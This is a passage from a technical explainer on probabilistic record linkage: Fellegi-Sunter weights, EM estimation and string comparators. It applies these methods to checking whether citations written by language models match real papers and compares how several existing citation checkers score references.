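| Match | 9 | +23.60 to +5.00 | 97.9% | 0.09% |
| Left to a person | 4 | +4.44 to −1.03 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
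| Non-match | 3 | −5.88 to −11.91 | 0.2% | 98.5% |

Reference A, at −1.03, is just inside the band that a person reviews. If the verifier allowed false non-links in 1% of matching pairs, it would classify A as a non-match.

By the theorem, no other rule with the same two error rates leaves a smaller share of either matching or non-matching pairs undecided. In the example, the error rates are 0.09% and 0.2%, slightly below the limits. Reaching the limits exactly would require deciding some borderline vectors at random, which Fellegi and Sunter's full version of the rule allows.

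The theorem doesn't use the starting odds, because each error rate concerns only one kind of pair. The starting odds affect every match probability but not the order of the vectors. As Binette and Steorts point out, thresholds on the match probability therefore give the same decisions as equivalent thresholds on the weight. According to Statistics Canada, Elections Canada now does something similar for its voter register, comparing a probability with an error tolerance.

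The theorem assumes that m and u are known, and it shows that the rule is best only for the chosen comparison. A verifier that recorded whether a title was nearly right could do better than the best rule that uses only "agree" and "disagree". The theorem also doesn't determine which error rates to choose.

### Estimating the probabilities without labels

m and u are easy to estimate by counting in a large sample of pairs already sorted into matches and non-matches, but usually no such sample exists. Fellegi and Sunter showed that the unlabelled pairs can be enough. With three fields there are seven unknowns: an m and a u for each field, and the number of matching pairs. Counting how often each field agrees, how often each combination of two agrees, and how often all three agree gives seven equations.

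This works because fields agree together more often than they would by chance. If the fields are conditionally independent, the only explanation is that some of the pairs match.

Most later work uses the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Winkler and Matthew Jaro separately applied to record linkage in the late 1980s. It goes as follows:

1. Guess the m- and u-probabilities and the share of pairs that match.
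2. Use these guesses to calculate a match probability for every pair.
3. Recalculate each m-probability as the share of pairs that agree on the field, counting each pair in proportion to its match probability. Do the same for u, counting each pair in proportion to its probability of not matching. The new share of matches is the average match probability.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers settle.

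For example, suppose three pairs have match probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and only the first two agree on the year. The new m-probability for the year is (0.9 + 0.5) ÷ (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2), or 0.875. The new u-probability is (0.1 + 0.5) ÷ (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.8), or about 0.43.

EM finds the two groups that best explain the patterns of agreement, but these may not be the matches and the non-matches. In a census, members of one family share a surname, address and telephone number, so the records of a brother and sister look much like a match. Papers by one research team at one conference could cause the same problem.

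Winkler and Thibaudeau found that EM's raw estimates of the m-probabilities were too far below 1 and those of the u-probabilities too far above 0. They corrected this partly by hand. For example, they set the m-probability for first names to 0.9999 so that different first names would count heavily against matching two relatives.

They also tried models that allowed for interactions among fields instead of assuming independence. These models fitted the data about 200 times as well by a standard statistical measure, but generally linked records no better. Their results could also depend on the initial guesses.

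Another of their comparisons is more worrying for anyone who wants to read the scores as probabilities, because it shows that weights can sort pairs well even when the probabilities behind them are wrong. Because they knew the correct pairs, they could calculate weights from the true m-probabilities for each field. In St Louis these weights linked 9,276 correct pairs automatically, while weights from EM linked 9,587 with the same number of false links. EM also did better in Columbia, Missouri, though slightly worse in rural Washington.

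### When the fields depend on each other

The independence assumption rarely holds exactly. Splink's guide, *Fast probabilistic data linkage at scale*, warns that city is almost perfectly correlated with postcode, and gender is highly correlated with first name. In references, a journal's volume number usually follows from the year.

If a verifier entered the year twice by mistake, an agreeing year would add 3.41 to the total twice, raising the odds by a factor of about 113 instead of 10.6 with no new evidence. Counting year and volume separately has a similar but smaller effect. Disagreements can also be double-counted, which matters for references written by language models because their errors cluster.

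Fellegi and Sunter warned that without independence the weights lose their meaning as probabilities, but they still expected the links to be mostly right if the records contained enough identifying information. Binette and Steorts describe a 2019 study that supports this. In it, modelling the dependence between fields improved accuracy when the fields were poor at telling records apart, but made little difference when they were good at it. This is reassuring for a verifier that only has to pick the right record, but less so for one that also reports a match probability, such as 0.96, to an editor.

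The model also scores each pair separately, although a reference normally describes only one work. If a search returned two different papers with similar titles, each could get a match probability of 0.9, but the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1 if at most one paper is the right match. Jaro dealt with this in census work by first choosing the set of one-to-one pairs with the highest total weight, then applying the thresholds.

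### Same work or not

The model gives a match probability, not field accuracy, and the two can differ widely. With the figures used for Reference A and even starting odds, four possible references would score as follows:

| Correct fields | Field accuracy | Match weight | Match probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title, year, venue | 3 of 4 | +12.72 | 0.9999 |
| Title, first author | 2 of 4 | +12.10 | 0.9998 |
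| Year, venue | 2 of 4 | −0.41 | 0.43 |
| Title only | 1 of 4 | +1.23 | 0.70 |

Two of these references have the same field accuracy, but one is almost certainly a match and the other has a match probability near 0.5. The reference with only its title correct has a higher match probability than the one with a correct year and venue. The reference with the highest match probability, 0.9999, names the wrong first author, and an editor who saw only that probability would have no reason to suspect an error.

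A's score of 0.33 is the probability that it describes the Self-Refine record. The remaining 0.67 is the probability that A describes another paper or no paper at all, and the model does not divide it between these two possibilities.

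## Giving weight to fields that nearly agree

Reference A's match probability was only 0.33 because the calculation treated a title with one wrong word as completely wrong. A verifier can fix this by measuring how similar the two values are and then converting the similarity into a match weight. Both steps depend on the field, because a similarity that is good evidence for a first name may be worthless for a year.

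### Comparing names

Record-linkage programs often compare names with a string comparator that Jaro introduced in the 1980s and Winkler extended. Yancey (2005), in *Evaluating String Comparator Performance for Record Linkage*, gives Jaro's formula in this form:

Jaro similarity = 1/3 × (c/L1 + c/L2 + (c − t)/c)

L1 and L2 are the lengths of the two strings, and c is the number of common characters. A character counts as common only if its positions in the two strings differ by less than half the length of the longer string, rounded down. The number of transpositions, t, is half the number of common characters that are out of order, also rounded down. If the strings have no common characters, the similarity is 0.

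Winkler's version adds a bonus for strings that begin the same way:

Jaro-Winkler similarity = Jaro similarity + p/10 × (1 − Jaro similarity)

Here p is the number of identical characters at the start, up to a maximum of four.

Suppose a reference misspells the surname Weimer as "Wiemer". All six letters are common, because the swapped "e" and "i" have each moved by only one place. Two letters are out of order, so t is 1. The Jaro similarity is 1/3 × (6/6 + 6/6 + 5/6), or 0.944. Only the "W" agrees at the start, so the bonus is 0.1 × 0.056, and the Jaro-Winkler similarity is 0.95. The edit-based measure used earlier for titles counts two edits in six letters and gives 0.67.

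This leniency suits names, where people often swap or drop a letter. Porter and Winkler, in *Approximate String Comparison and its Effect on an Advanced Record Linkage System*, trace the bonus to a 1984 study for the Chemical Abstracts Service, which found that errors are rarest at the start of a string and become more common with each later position. "Marhta" and "Martha" score 0.961, slightly more than the Weimer pair, because their first three letters agree. When Yancey compared variants of the formula on names from the 1990 and 2000 US censuses, the bonus consistently helped, though only a little.

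The comparator does badly with double surnames. By my calculation, "Garcia Marquez" has a similarity of 0.89 to "Garcia" but only 0.48 to "Marquez", because most of the letters in "Marquez" are too far from the matching letters in the full surname to count. Yancey found this problem in sets of mostly Hispanic surnames. A hybrid that used an edit-based score whenever that score was higher did much better on these sets but took about three times as long to compute. A verifier would have the same problem whenever a reference gives only half of an author's surname.

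### Comparing titles

Cohen, Ravikumar and Fienberg (2003), in *A Comparison of String Distance Metrics for Name-Matching Tasks*, remark that Jaro's comparator and Winkler's extension seem intended mainly for short strings such as personal names. This is probably because the distance within which letters count as common grows with the length of the strings, so almost any letter in a long title can be matched. "A Survey of Soil Chemistry" and the title of the Self-Refine paper share no words, yet 19 of the 26 characters in the shorter title count as common, and the Jaro similarity is 0.56. Winkler's bonus causes a different problem, since any two titles that begin with "A Survey of" receive the full bonus.

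Word-based comparators avoid both problems. The simplest is Jaccard similarity, the number of words two titles share divided by the number of distinct words across both. Reference A's title shares four words with the real title, out of six distinct words, for a similarity of 0.67. Reference B's title has all five of the real words plus "GPT-4", for a similarity of 0.83. Edit distance scored A higher, at 0.89 to B's 0.83, because it counts characters and B's addition is longer than A's change.

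Jaccard similarity gives "with" as much credit as "Self-Refine". TFIDF, a measure widely used in search engines, gives rare words more credit. Cohen and colleagues show that this is close to how record linkage would weight words. Under a few simplifying assumptions, Fellegi and Sunter's method weights a shared word by its rarity, using the same formula as for a shared surname.

Cohen and colleagues also tested string-comparison methods on 1,916 strings, each combining the author, title, date and venue of a reference. They scored each method by its best F1, an average of precision and recall that is high only when both are high. TFIDF reached 0.84, while a method that split the strings into words and compared the words by Jaro-Winkler similarity reached 0.76.

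On census-like data with many misspellings, however, the word-based methods did poorly because they treat a misspelled word as a different word. A combined method, SoftTFIDF, counts two words as shared if their Jaro-Winkler similarity is above 0.9. It scored 0.85 on the reference strings, slightly better than TFIDF. It would match "Iteratve" to "Iterative" in a title but count "Improvement" and "Refinement" as different words. That seems right for references, since the first is a typing error and the second changes the title's meaning.

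### Interpolating between two weights

A similarity of 0.95 does not mean that a field should get 95% of its agreement weight. The Census Bureau software that Yancey describes uses this formula:

weight = agreement weight − 4.5 × (agreement weight − disagreement weight) × (1 − similarity)

If the result is below the disagreement weight, the program uses the disagreement weight instead. This happens at any similarity below 0.778.

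With the earlier first-author weights of +6.57 for agreement and −4.31 for disagreement, "Wiemer" would get +4.12. A 5% drop in similarity therefore reduces the weight by more than a third. If the agreement and disagreement weights are equal and opposite, a similarity of 0.889 gives a weight of zero, and anything lower counts against a match.

The formula is convenient because it needs only the two weights that the verifier already has. But it uses 4.5 for every field, and Winkler showed that fields differ. Winkler divided the similarity scale into narrow bands and compared how often known matching and non-matching pairs in the census files fell into each. In St Louis, a similarity between 0.78 and 0.80 had a weight of +0.83 for first names, which is weak evidence for a match, and −1.49 for surnames, which is evidence against one.

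Winkler then approximated these results with straight lines. Above a similarity of b1, a field gets its full agreement weight. Between b2 and b1, the interpolation formula applies with a1 in place of 4.5, and below b2 it applies with a larger constant, a2. The last two columns of this table show the resulting weights for a field whose agreement and disagreement weights are +4 and −4.

| Field | b1 | b2 | a1 | a2 | Weight at similarity 0.90 | Weight at similarity 0.80 |
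|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 0.92 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3.0 | +2.8 | +1.6 |
| Surname | 0.96 | 0.88 | 3.0 | 4.5 | +1.6 | −3.2 |
| House number | 0.98 | 0.83 | 4.5 | 7.5 | +0.4 | −4.0 |

The weight falls fastest for house numbers, which makes sense because a house number with one different digit usually belongs to another house. Page and volume numbers are probably more like house numbers than like first names.

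The lines do not meet, so a tiny difference in spelling can have a large effect on the total. In the example, a first name's weight falls from +1 to −2 as its similarity drops just below 0.75.

### How much the comparators helped

Winkler tested these methods on records from a 1988 rehearsal for the US census and a follow-up survey. The table shows how many correct pairs the program linked without human help, at a false match rate of about 0.2%. The first two columns of results use the same m- and u-probabilities, and the last two use probabilities estimated by EM.

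| Area | Correct pairs | Exact comparison only | With Jaro's comparator | EM, with Jaro's comparator | EM, with Winkler's comparator and weight curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St Louis | 10,291 | 7,899 | 9,276 | 9,587 | 9,639 |
| Columbia, Missouri | 6,984 | 6,449 | 6,655 | 6,719 | 6,762 |
| Rural Washington | 1,950 | 1,250 | 1,765 | 1,749 | 1,795 |

Giving any weight to near agreement made by far the largest difference. In rural Washington it raised the share of correct pairs linked automatically from 64% to 91%. In St Louis it reduced the number of pairs left for clerks from 2,061 to 736. Winkler's improved comparator and field-specific curves then added only 52 pairs in St Louis, 43 in Columbia and 46 in Washington.

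A verifier may not get such good results. The census files had 14 fields to compare, including address, telephone number and age, and Winkler noted that this made the results better than one might expect in general. A reference has fewer fields, so an error in weighting the title is harder to offset with the others.

More elaborate comparators can also make results worse. Porter and Winkler tried one that gave partial credit for letters that typists or scanners confuse, and a further bonus for long strings with many characters in common. In the largest of their three tests, at the same 0.2% error rate, the number of correct pairs linked automatically fell from 9,696 to 9,434. The new comparator gave higher similarities ("Jon" and "Jan" went from 0 to 0.86), but they kept the weighting function that Winkler had developed for the old one, which may explain the loss. Anyone who changes a verifier's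 comparator should therefore expect to re-estimate its weights.

### Using agreement levels

A verifier can sort similarities into a few agreement levels, such as exact, near and different, instead of interpolating. Each level has its own m-probability and u-probability, and its weight is log2(m/u), as for a simple agreement.

Sorting similarity values into levels lets one model work for every field, as Sadinle (2016) explains in *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage*. Comparators for different fields produce different ranges of values, so a model of the raw similarities has to be tailored to each field. Sadinle uses four levels, from no disagreement to extreme disagreement.

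Existing programs use similar schemes. In *Online Supplementary Information for Using a Probabilistic Model to Assist Merging*, Enamorado, Fifield and Imai (2018) describe a test on 500 records in which their program fastLink used three levels of agreement for names, with boundaries at Jaro-Winkler similarities of 0.94 and 0.88. Splink lets the user define any number of levels. It checks them in order, starting with an exact match, and assigns each pair to the first level that fits.

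The guide *Choosing String Comparators*, from Splink's documentation, shows why one cut-off is often not enough. "Richard" has a similarity of 0.95 to the typing error "iRchard" and 0.74 to "Rachael", a different name. With a single cut-off at 0.7, the two would count as equally good evidence. With several levels, the model can learn to give "Rachael" less weight. The guide also shows a limit of string similarity, since the nickname "Dick" scores only 0.60, below "Rachael".

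Levels can also use comparisons not based on spelling, which is important for years because string comparators handle them badly. By my calculation, the Jaro-Winkler similarity of "2023" and "2024" is 0.88, and that of "2023" and "2003" is 0.87, although the second pair is twenty years apart. A verifier can instead use the levels "same year", "one year apart" and "further apart". It could also have a venue level for references that give arXiv when the record gives a conference. This mismatch is common among correct references, so it should count less against a match than the wrong conference would.

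More levels mean more probabilities to estimate, and EM can converge to poor values for them. fastLink uses only starting values that make agreement more likely than disagreement among matching pairs, and less likely among non-matching pairs. Enamorado and colleagues report that this constraint dramatically improved the model's performance.

In *Adjusting Match Weights to Partial Levels of String Agreement in Data Linkage*, Resnick, Mirel and colleagues measured how much several levels of agreement add to a single cut-off. They linked patients in a 2016 US hospital survey to a national index of deaths and checked the links with social security numbers. One version gave a name its full agreement weight at any Jaro-Winkler similarity of 0.85 or more. The other had separate levels starting at 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.

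When links with a match probability above 0.91 were accepted, the single cut-off found 98.3% of the true matches and the levels found 98.8%. In both versions, 99.5% of the accepted links were correct. The levels therefore cut missed matches by about 30%, but the single cut-off had missed only 1.7% of the true matches. Like Winkler's results, this suggests that a verifier gains more from recognising near agreement at all than from grading it finely.

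Resnick and colleagues also calculated a separate u-probability for each name at each level. For "Susan", they counted how often the name on a non-matching record was at least 85% similar to "Susan". This extends the idea that rare values count for more, but a rare name can resemble a common one. Madaan may be a rare surname, but if many authors are called Madan, a reference to "Madan" is weaker evidence for Madaan than the rarity of Madaan suggests.

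### Estimating a continuous curve

Levels lose some information, because a title with a similarity just above a boundary gets the same weight as one far above it. In principle, every similarity value could have its own weight, based on how common that value is among matching and non-matching pairs. But so many weights are hard to estimate from limited data, so Winkler fitted straight lines to the bands.

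In *Partial Agreements in Probabilistic Linkages*, Brown, Randall and colleagues compared several ways to calculate such weights, on synthetic data with different amounts of corruption and then on real administrative records. A general-purpose curve estimated from synthetic data greatly improved linkage on most datasets, but the best results required a curve fitted to each dataset. Someone building a verifier could therefore start with a borrowed curve, though one fitted to references may work better.

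### Scoring Reference A again

Agreement levels are the easiest of these methods to apply to Reference A. For title and year, the table splits the earlier "disagree" category into two levels. The probabilities are again illustrative. A title counts as "near" if it is not identical but has an edit-based similarity of at least 0.80.

| Field | Level | m | u | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Exact | 0.90 | 0.001 | +9.81 |
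| Title | Near | 0.08 | 0.0005 | +7.32 |
| Title | Different | 0.02 | 0.9985 | −5.64 |
| Year | Same | 0.85 | 0.08 | +3.41 |
| Year | One year apart | 0.12 | 0.14 | −0.22 |
| Year | Further apart | 0.03 | 0.78 | −4.70 |

A's near title now adds 7.32 to the total instead of subtracting 3.32, and its year subtracts only 0.22 instead of 2.62. The first author still adds 6.57, and "arXiv" still counts as a wrong venue and subtracts 1.66. The total rises from −1.03 to +12.01. With even starting odds, the match probability rises from 0.33 to about 0.9998.

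The extra levels also make real disagreements count more. "A Survey of Soil Chemistry" would now get −5.64 instead of −3.32, because it no longer shares a category with titles that are nearly right. A year that is off by forty would get −4.70 instead of −2.62.

### Why a near match is not worth half

In the table, a near match on title keeps about three-quarters of the weight of an exact match, while a near match on year keeps none. Some scoring rules for information extraction give a near match half credit instead. Here, the weight depends on whether near agreement is more common among matching pairs than among other pairs.

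Unrelated papers rarely have nearly identical titles, so a near match in title is strong evidence that the reference is to this paper. But unrelated papers are often published one year apart, because every year has two neighbours. In the example, 14% of non-matching pairs are one year apart, compared with 12% of matching pairs, so a one-year difference gets a weight just below zero.

The weight of a near match can also be strongly negative. Splink's *Comparison and ComparisonLevels* gives the example of a field that records gender as M or F. Unlike two surnames that differ by one letter, these values are not similar at all. An arXiv identifier with one wrong digit is a less extreme case, because it may be a typing error or the correct identifier of another paper.

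Near agreement can be better evidence than exact agreement. In all three of Winkler's census areas, surnames with a similarity between 0.96 and 0.98 had a higher weight than those between 0.98 and 1, a band that includes exact matches. In St Louis the weights were 1.63 and 1.35. A likely reason is that relatives and neighbours often share a surname, whereas two different people rarely have surnames that differ by one letter. Titles such as "Editorial" and "Introduction" could have a similar effect in references, because many different works share them.

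### What Reference B's score means

Reference B has a nearly matching title and the wrong first author. With the same figures, these two fields give 7.32 − 4.31 = +3.01, a match probability of about 0.89. If the verifier had treated the title as a plain disagreement, the total would have been −7.63 and the probability about 0.005. This calculation leaves out B's correct arXiv identifier, which would raise the probability further.

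The 0.89 only indicates which record the verifier should compare B with, field by field. It is not a good mark for B, whose author list is still invented.

B's score also depends much more than A's on where the "near" level begins. B's title has an edit-based similarity of 0.83, so it barely qualifies as near. If the boundary were 0.85, the title would count as different, the total would be −9.95, and the match probability would fall from 0.89 to 0.001. A's title, with a similarity of 0.89, would still count as near.

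The u-probability for near titles also matters, and it is higher among the results of a title search. If 2% of the wrong papers in those results have a near title, the weight for a near title falls from +7.32 to +2.00. A's match probability drops only slightly, to 0.99, because its first author is also right. B's drops to 0.17, which changes it from a probable match to a probable non-match.

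## How existing citation checkers score a reference

In most existing citation checkers, the designers decide which fields of a reference matter and by how much, rather than weighting them with m- and u-probabilities. They then set cut-offs that turn the result into a label. Different checkers' rules treat the same error very differently.

### All-or-nothing rules

The strictest formula comes from *CiteAudit*. Its verifier compares five fields with the record it retrieves, gives each a 1 if they are consistent and a 0 if they are not, and multiplies the results:

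score = title × authors × identifier × venue × year

If any field scores 0, the product is 0 and the verifier labels the reference fake. The score therefore shows only whether field accuracy is 100%.

The formula has no weights, but the score depends heavily on what counts as consistent. The designers chose the rules for this and wrote them into the prompt of the language model that makes the comparison. Titles must match word for word, apart from case, punctuation, spacing and hyphens. Author lists may use initials or "et al.". A preprint may differ from the published version in venue, and their dates may be up to two years apart.

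References A and B then score as follows, if A's missing identifier counts as consistent and B's venue and year are right:

- A: 0 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0
- B: 0 × 0 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0

A fails because of one word. Changing "Improvement" to "Refinement" would raise its score to 1, and the verifier would accept it despite the wrong year.

*CiteAudit* tests this verifier on two sets of references. The first has 3,586 real references and 2,500 that the researchers deliberately corrupted. The verifier caught 97.1% of the corrupted references and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the real ones. The second set has 2,889 correct references and 467 faulty ones from actual manuscripts. The verifier caught 95.1% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 5.2% of the correct ones, but its precision fell from 94.7% to 74.9%, mostly because faulty references were rarer in this set.

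The published prompt does not fully explain these results. Under its rules, the model should accept any reference whose title and authors match, and the prompt doesn't include the identifier. Yet the verifier missed at most 72 of the 500 corrupted references whose only error is in the venue, year or identifier. The system may therefore have been stricter in practice than its written rules.

Some checkers pass or fail a reference on its title alone. The program in *HalluCiteChecker* (2026) returns true if it finds a title with an edit-based similarity of at least 0.9, and false otherwise. This threshold comes from earlier work, including the audit by Sakai and colleagues. A's title scores 0.89, so it fails this test but would pass at the 0.85 threshold that İlter uses.

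### Weighted sums with cut-offs

A weighted sum gives partial credit. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, score each candidate record with this formula:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.20 × authors + 0.15 × year + 0.05 × venue

The title, author and venue terms are similarities from 0 to 1. The year gets 1 if exact, 0.5 if off by one, and 0 otherwise. An overall score of 0.85 or more means "Existing", 0.60 to 0.85 means "Unresolved", and anything lower means "Fabricated". Zhao and colleagues gave the title the most weight because they found it the most discriminating field in practice, but they describe the weights and cut-offs as design choices.

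Their title measure is the token-set ratio, which compares the words in two titles regardless of order. It gives A's title about 0.91. It gives B's title a perfect 1, because it does so whenever one title contains every word of the other, and B only adds words. Suppose also that the author term is the share of the reference's listed surnames that appear in the record, and that "arXiv" counts as a wrong venue. The scores are:

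- A: 0.60 × 0.91 + 0.20 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.82
- B: 0.60 × 1 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.80

Both references are unresolved, and the one with invented authors scores almost as high as the one with a correct first author. If the verifier accepted "arXiv", A would rise to 0.87 and count as existing. B would still be unresolved if its year and venue were wrong, because its title alone earns 0.60.

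Because of the weights, a reference with a perfect title score can't be labelled fabricated, and one with a completely wrong author list can't score above 0.80, so it can't be labelled existing. Every real title with invented authors therefore falls into the middle category.

Zhao and colleagues used the rule to study how instructions affect references that models write from memory. They gave four models 144 questions under five sets of instructions and collected 17,443 references. No model had more than 47.5% of its references labelled existing under any set of instructions. Asking for papers from a recent range of years lowered this share more than any other single instruction. Claude Sonnet's share fell from 38.1% to 11.9%, although nearly all its references gave a year in the requested range.

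Between 36% and 61% of references were unresolved, so the results depend heavily on what that label means. The researchers checked 100 references by hand:

| Label from the rule | Existed | Unresolved | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing (32) | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| Unresolved (35) | 4 | 15 | 16 |
| Fabricated (33) | 2 | 2 | 29 |

The two outer labels are fairly reliable, but only four of the 35 references in the middle category could be confirmed as real, even though all 35 scored at least 0.60. The score measures how closely a reference matches the best candidate record, so reading 0.80 as an 80% chance that the work exists would be badly wrong.

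### A weighted sum tested on known fabrications

Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, tested a similar rule in a public web tool. A language model extracts the fields, and the tool compares them with the closest papers in Semantic Scholar:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

Each term runs from 0 to 100. The tool labels a reference "verified" at 80 or more, "partial" from 60 to 80, and "likely hallucinated" below 60. The year doesn't affect the score. If the tool can't extract the authors or the journal, it uses the title's score for the missing term.

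Neralla and colleagues ran the tool on the 100 hallucinated references that GPTZero had listed from NeurIPS 2025 papers. It labelled 66 likely hallucinated, 28 partial and 6 verified. The detection rate is 94% if partial counts as a detection and 66% if it doesn't. The set contained no correct references, so the test doesn't measure how often the tool wrongly flags them, and the researchers point out that a tool that flagged everything would have scored perfectly.

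They also report the average score for each field:

| Field | Likely hallucinated | Partial | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 45.9 | 93.6 | 98.8 |
| Authors | 3.5 | 8.1 | 60.4 |
| Journal | 34.3 | 49.3 | 22.0 |

From this they conclude that authors are the decisive field and that their own weights, which favour the title, don't fit the evidence. The data don't fully support the first conclusion. Many of the fabricated references had convincing titles, so a good title is weak evidence that a reference is sound. But the title, not the authors, separated "likely hallucinated" from "partial". Finding the field that best separates real references from fabricated ones would also require real references, which the data lack.

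The rule for missing fields caused some of the errors. Two of the six fabrications that the tool verified had no extracted authors, so the tool used their title similarity as the author score. B has a title similarity of 83, no matching authors and no extracted journal, so it scores 0.60 × 83 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.15 × 83 = 62, which is partial. If the tool had also failed to read B's author list, the mismatched authors would no longer lower the score, which would rise to 83, and the tool would verify B.

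Another of the six had a perfect title score and an author score of 75. These scores fit a listed reference to MuSR, a real paper on multistep reasoning. According to Shmatko and colleagues, that reference omits two authors, adds one who didn't write the paper, and gives the wrong conference. If so, the tool correctly indicated that the work exists but wrongly implied that the reference's details were correct.

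### Subtracting points for errors

The rule in CheckIfExist, another free tool, treats an author mismatch as evidence against a reference. Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, gives this formula for references with a title similarity above 80 and an author similarity below 90:

confidence = title similarity − 0.5 × (100 − author similarity)

The tool then deducts 20 points for an author mismatch, 10 to 20 for a journal discrepancy, and 10 to 20 for each author who seems invented. It can add as many as 10 points if several databases confirm the authors.

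Before these adjustments, B would get 83 − 0.5 × 100 = 33. But A would get only about 42, because author similarity is calculated as the share of the record's authors that the reference names. "Madaan et al." names one of sixteen, or 6%. Neralla and colleagues instead calculate the share of the reference's authors who appear in the record, which for A is one of one, or 100%. Dividing by the number of authors in the record wrongly lowers the scores of references that use "et al."

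Abbonato says that the penalties were "empirically calibrated" to separate valid references from known hallucinations, but reports neither the data nor any test results.

The oldest of these point systems, from *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (Aljamaan, Temsah and colleagues, 2024), counts errors. It adds 2 points each for an error in the title, journal, authors or DOI, and 1 point each for an error in the publication date or web link. A reference that doesn't contain the keywords of the user's request also gets 1 point. The maximum is 11, and higher is worse.

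They chose the items after consulting two librarians and 23 physicians, and judged for themselves which errors were major. They then asked six chatbots for ten references on each of ten medical requests. Bard produced none. The median scores of the others were:

| Chatbot | Median score out of 11 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 11 |
| Bing | 11 |
| Perplexity | 7 |
| Elicit | 1 |
| SciSpace | 1 |

The score combines weighted field accuracy with a measure of relevance, so low scores are hard to interpret. SciSpace made no errors in titles, journals, authors or dates, but 60 of its 100 references lacked the keywords, so its median score of 1 mostly reflects correct references to papers on the wrong topic.

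The score also counts a missing item as an error. A would get at least 8 points under a literal reading of the rules, which is close to the score of a completely invented paper. It would get 2 points each for the title, the unnamed authors and the missing DOI, and 1 each for the year and the missing link.

### Ranking fields in tiers

In any weighted sum, enough agreement on minor fields can make up for a disagreement on a major one. GPTZero avoids this by ranking the fields. Shmatko and Esau, in *How does GPTZero's Hallucination Check detector work*, describe three tiers:

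1. Authors and title
2. URL and DOI, including arXiv identifiers
3. Publisher or journal, and publication date

The system labels each field "match", "partial match", "not match" or "unknown", with an extra "weak match" for authors. Fixed rules then turn these labels into a verdict:

- **Exist:** The authors and title match. If authors are missing, a matching title and a matching URL or DOI are enough. Very famous works also qualify.
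- **Exist with minor issues:** The reference meets the rule for "exist" but has an error in some field. It also gets this verdict if one first-tier field matches, the other partly matches, a URL or DOI matches, and no field fails to match.
- **Fake:** The authors or the title do not match. A weak author match also leads to this verdict if the URL or DOI is wrong, or if both are unknown and the journal is wrong. So does a reference that consists only of a broken link.
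- **Unknown:** The system cannot check the reference, for example because it cites private correspondence.
- **Unsure:** None of the other rules applies.

A language model helps to label the fields because spelling alone can mislead. The first Harry Potter book has "Philosopher's" in its British title where the American edition has "Sorcerer's", so a title with one different word can still name the same book. "The Girl with the Golden Tattoo" also differs by one word from "The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo", but they are not the same book. If the model labels A's title a non-match, A is fake. If it labels the title a partial match, A is unsure, because it has no URL or DOI to support it. B is fake either way because of its authors.

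The tiers reflect GPTZero's view of which fields are most diagnostic, not estimated frequencies. The verdicts indicate first whether the work exists and then, if it does, whether the reference's details are right. This separates the match decision from field accuracy, at least for references with the right title and authors.

GPTZero tested the system on 98 difficult references and on 419 real ones from published papers. In the first set, the system identified 94.2% of the fakes, and 96.1% of its "fake" verdicts were correct. Only 11 references in that set had minor issues, and the system identified 5 of them (45.5%). It wrongly called two of the 419 real references fake, a false positive rate of 0.5%.

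Other researchers report much higher rates. GPTZero flagged 47% of the correct references from manuscripts in *CiteAudit* and 37% of the real references in PDFs that Li and colleagues tested. Both tests allowed only two verdicts, so some "partial match" results may have counted as flags. But counting every reference that GPTZero didn't fully match in its own test as a flag would still give a rate of only 7%. The tests may also have used different versions of the system. Two-thirds of the real references in Li and colleagues' benchmark contain formatting changes or shortened author lists, which could make them harder to recognise.

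### Sorting errors by severity

Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *CITECHECK*, use data to set their cut-offs. Their system finds the closest real publication and has a language model rate the reference's agreement with it from 0 to 10. It then assigns one of three labels:

- Exact, at 7.25 or more: a real work with correct details
- Minor, from 1.25 to 7.25: a real work with one or more wrong details
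- Major, below 1.25: no sufficiently similar work

Khajavi and colleagues built a benchmark of 982 physics references. They left 356 unchanged and used GPT-4o-mini to alter the rest, corrupting the details of 300 and turning 326 into invented papers. To choose the cut-offs, they tried every pair in steps of 0.25 on 190 references and kept the pair that classified them best. On the remaining 792, the system labelled 88.9% correctly. The best general-purpose model, which had web search and 27 worked examples, got 83.2% right.

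The tuned cut-offs don't quite match the rating instructions. The prompt reserves 2 and 3 for references that describe a different paper or are heavily corrupted, but the cut-offs label any reference rated 2 or 3 "minor". A likely reason is that the invented papers were easy to spot and almost all got 0 or 1. The researchers had told GPT-4o-mini to put at least one made-up name in each invented title, which produced titles such as "Temporal Dynamics of Quantum Gravitational Waves Using the HelioTrace Method". Subtler fabrications might have led to a higher cut-off.

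The ratings also aren't probabilities, because they mix the match decision with field accuracy. Tuning the cut-offs doesn't change what a rating of 6 means.

A second model reviews suspicious cases, such as an identifier that leads to a paper with a very different title. Without this review, accuracy fell to 84.9%. B's title may be too similar to the real one to trigger the review.

Li and colleagues reject a single similarity score altogether because it hides which fields differ. Their verifier, CiteTracer, labels each field as matching, mismatching or missing, then assigns one or more of 12 codes:

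| Class | Code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Real | R1 | Exact match |
| | R2 | Formatting difference, such as an abbreviated venue |
| | R3 | Author list shortened with "et al." |
| Potential | P1 | Nickname or different spelling of an author's name |
| | P2 | Non-academic source, such as a blog post |
| | P3 | Minor detail, such as pages, that no database records |
| Hallucinated | H1 | Wrong title |
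| | H2 | Wrong authors |
| | H3 | Wrong venue |
| | H4 | Wrong year |
| | H5 | Wrong identifier |
| | H6 | Minor detail that a database contradicts |

The distinction between P3 and H6 is useful because it separates details the verifier merely can't confirm, such as a page range, from those it has evidence against.

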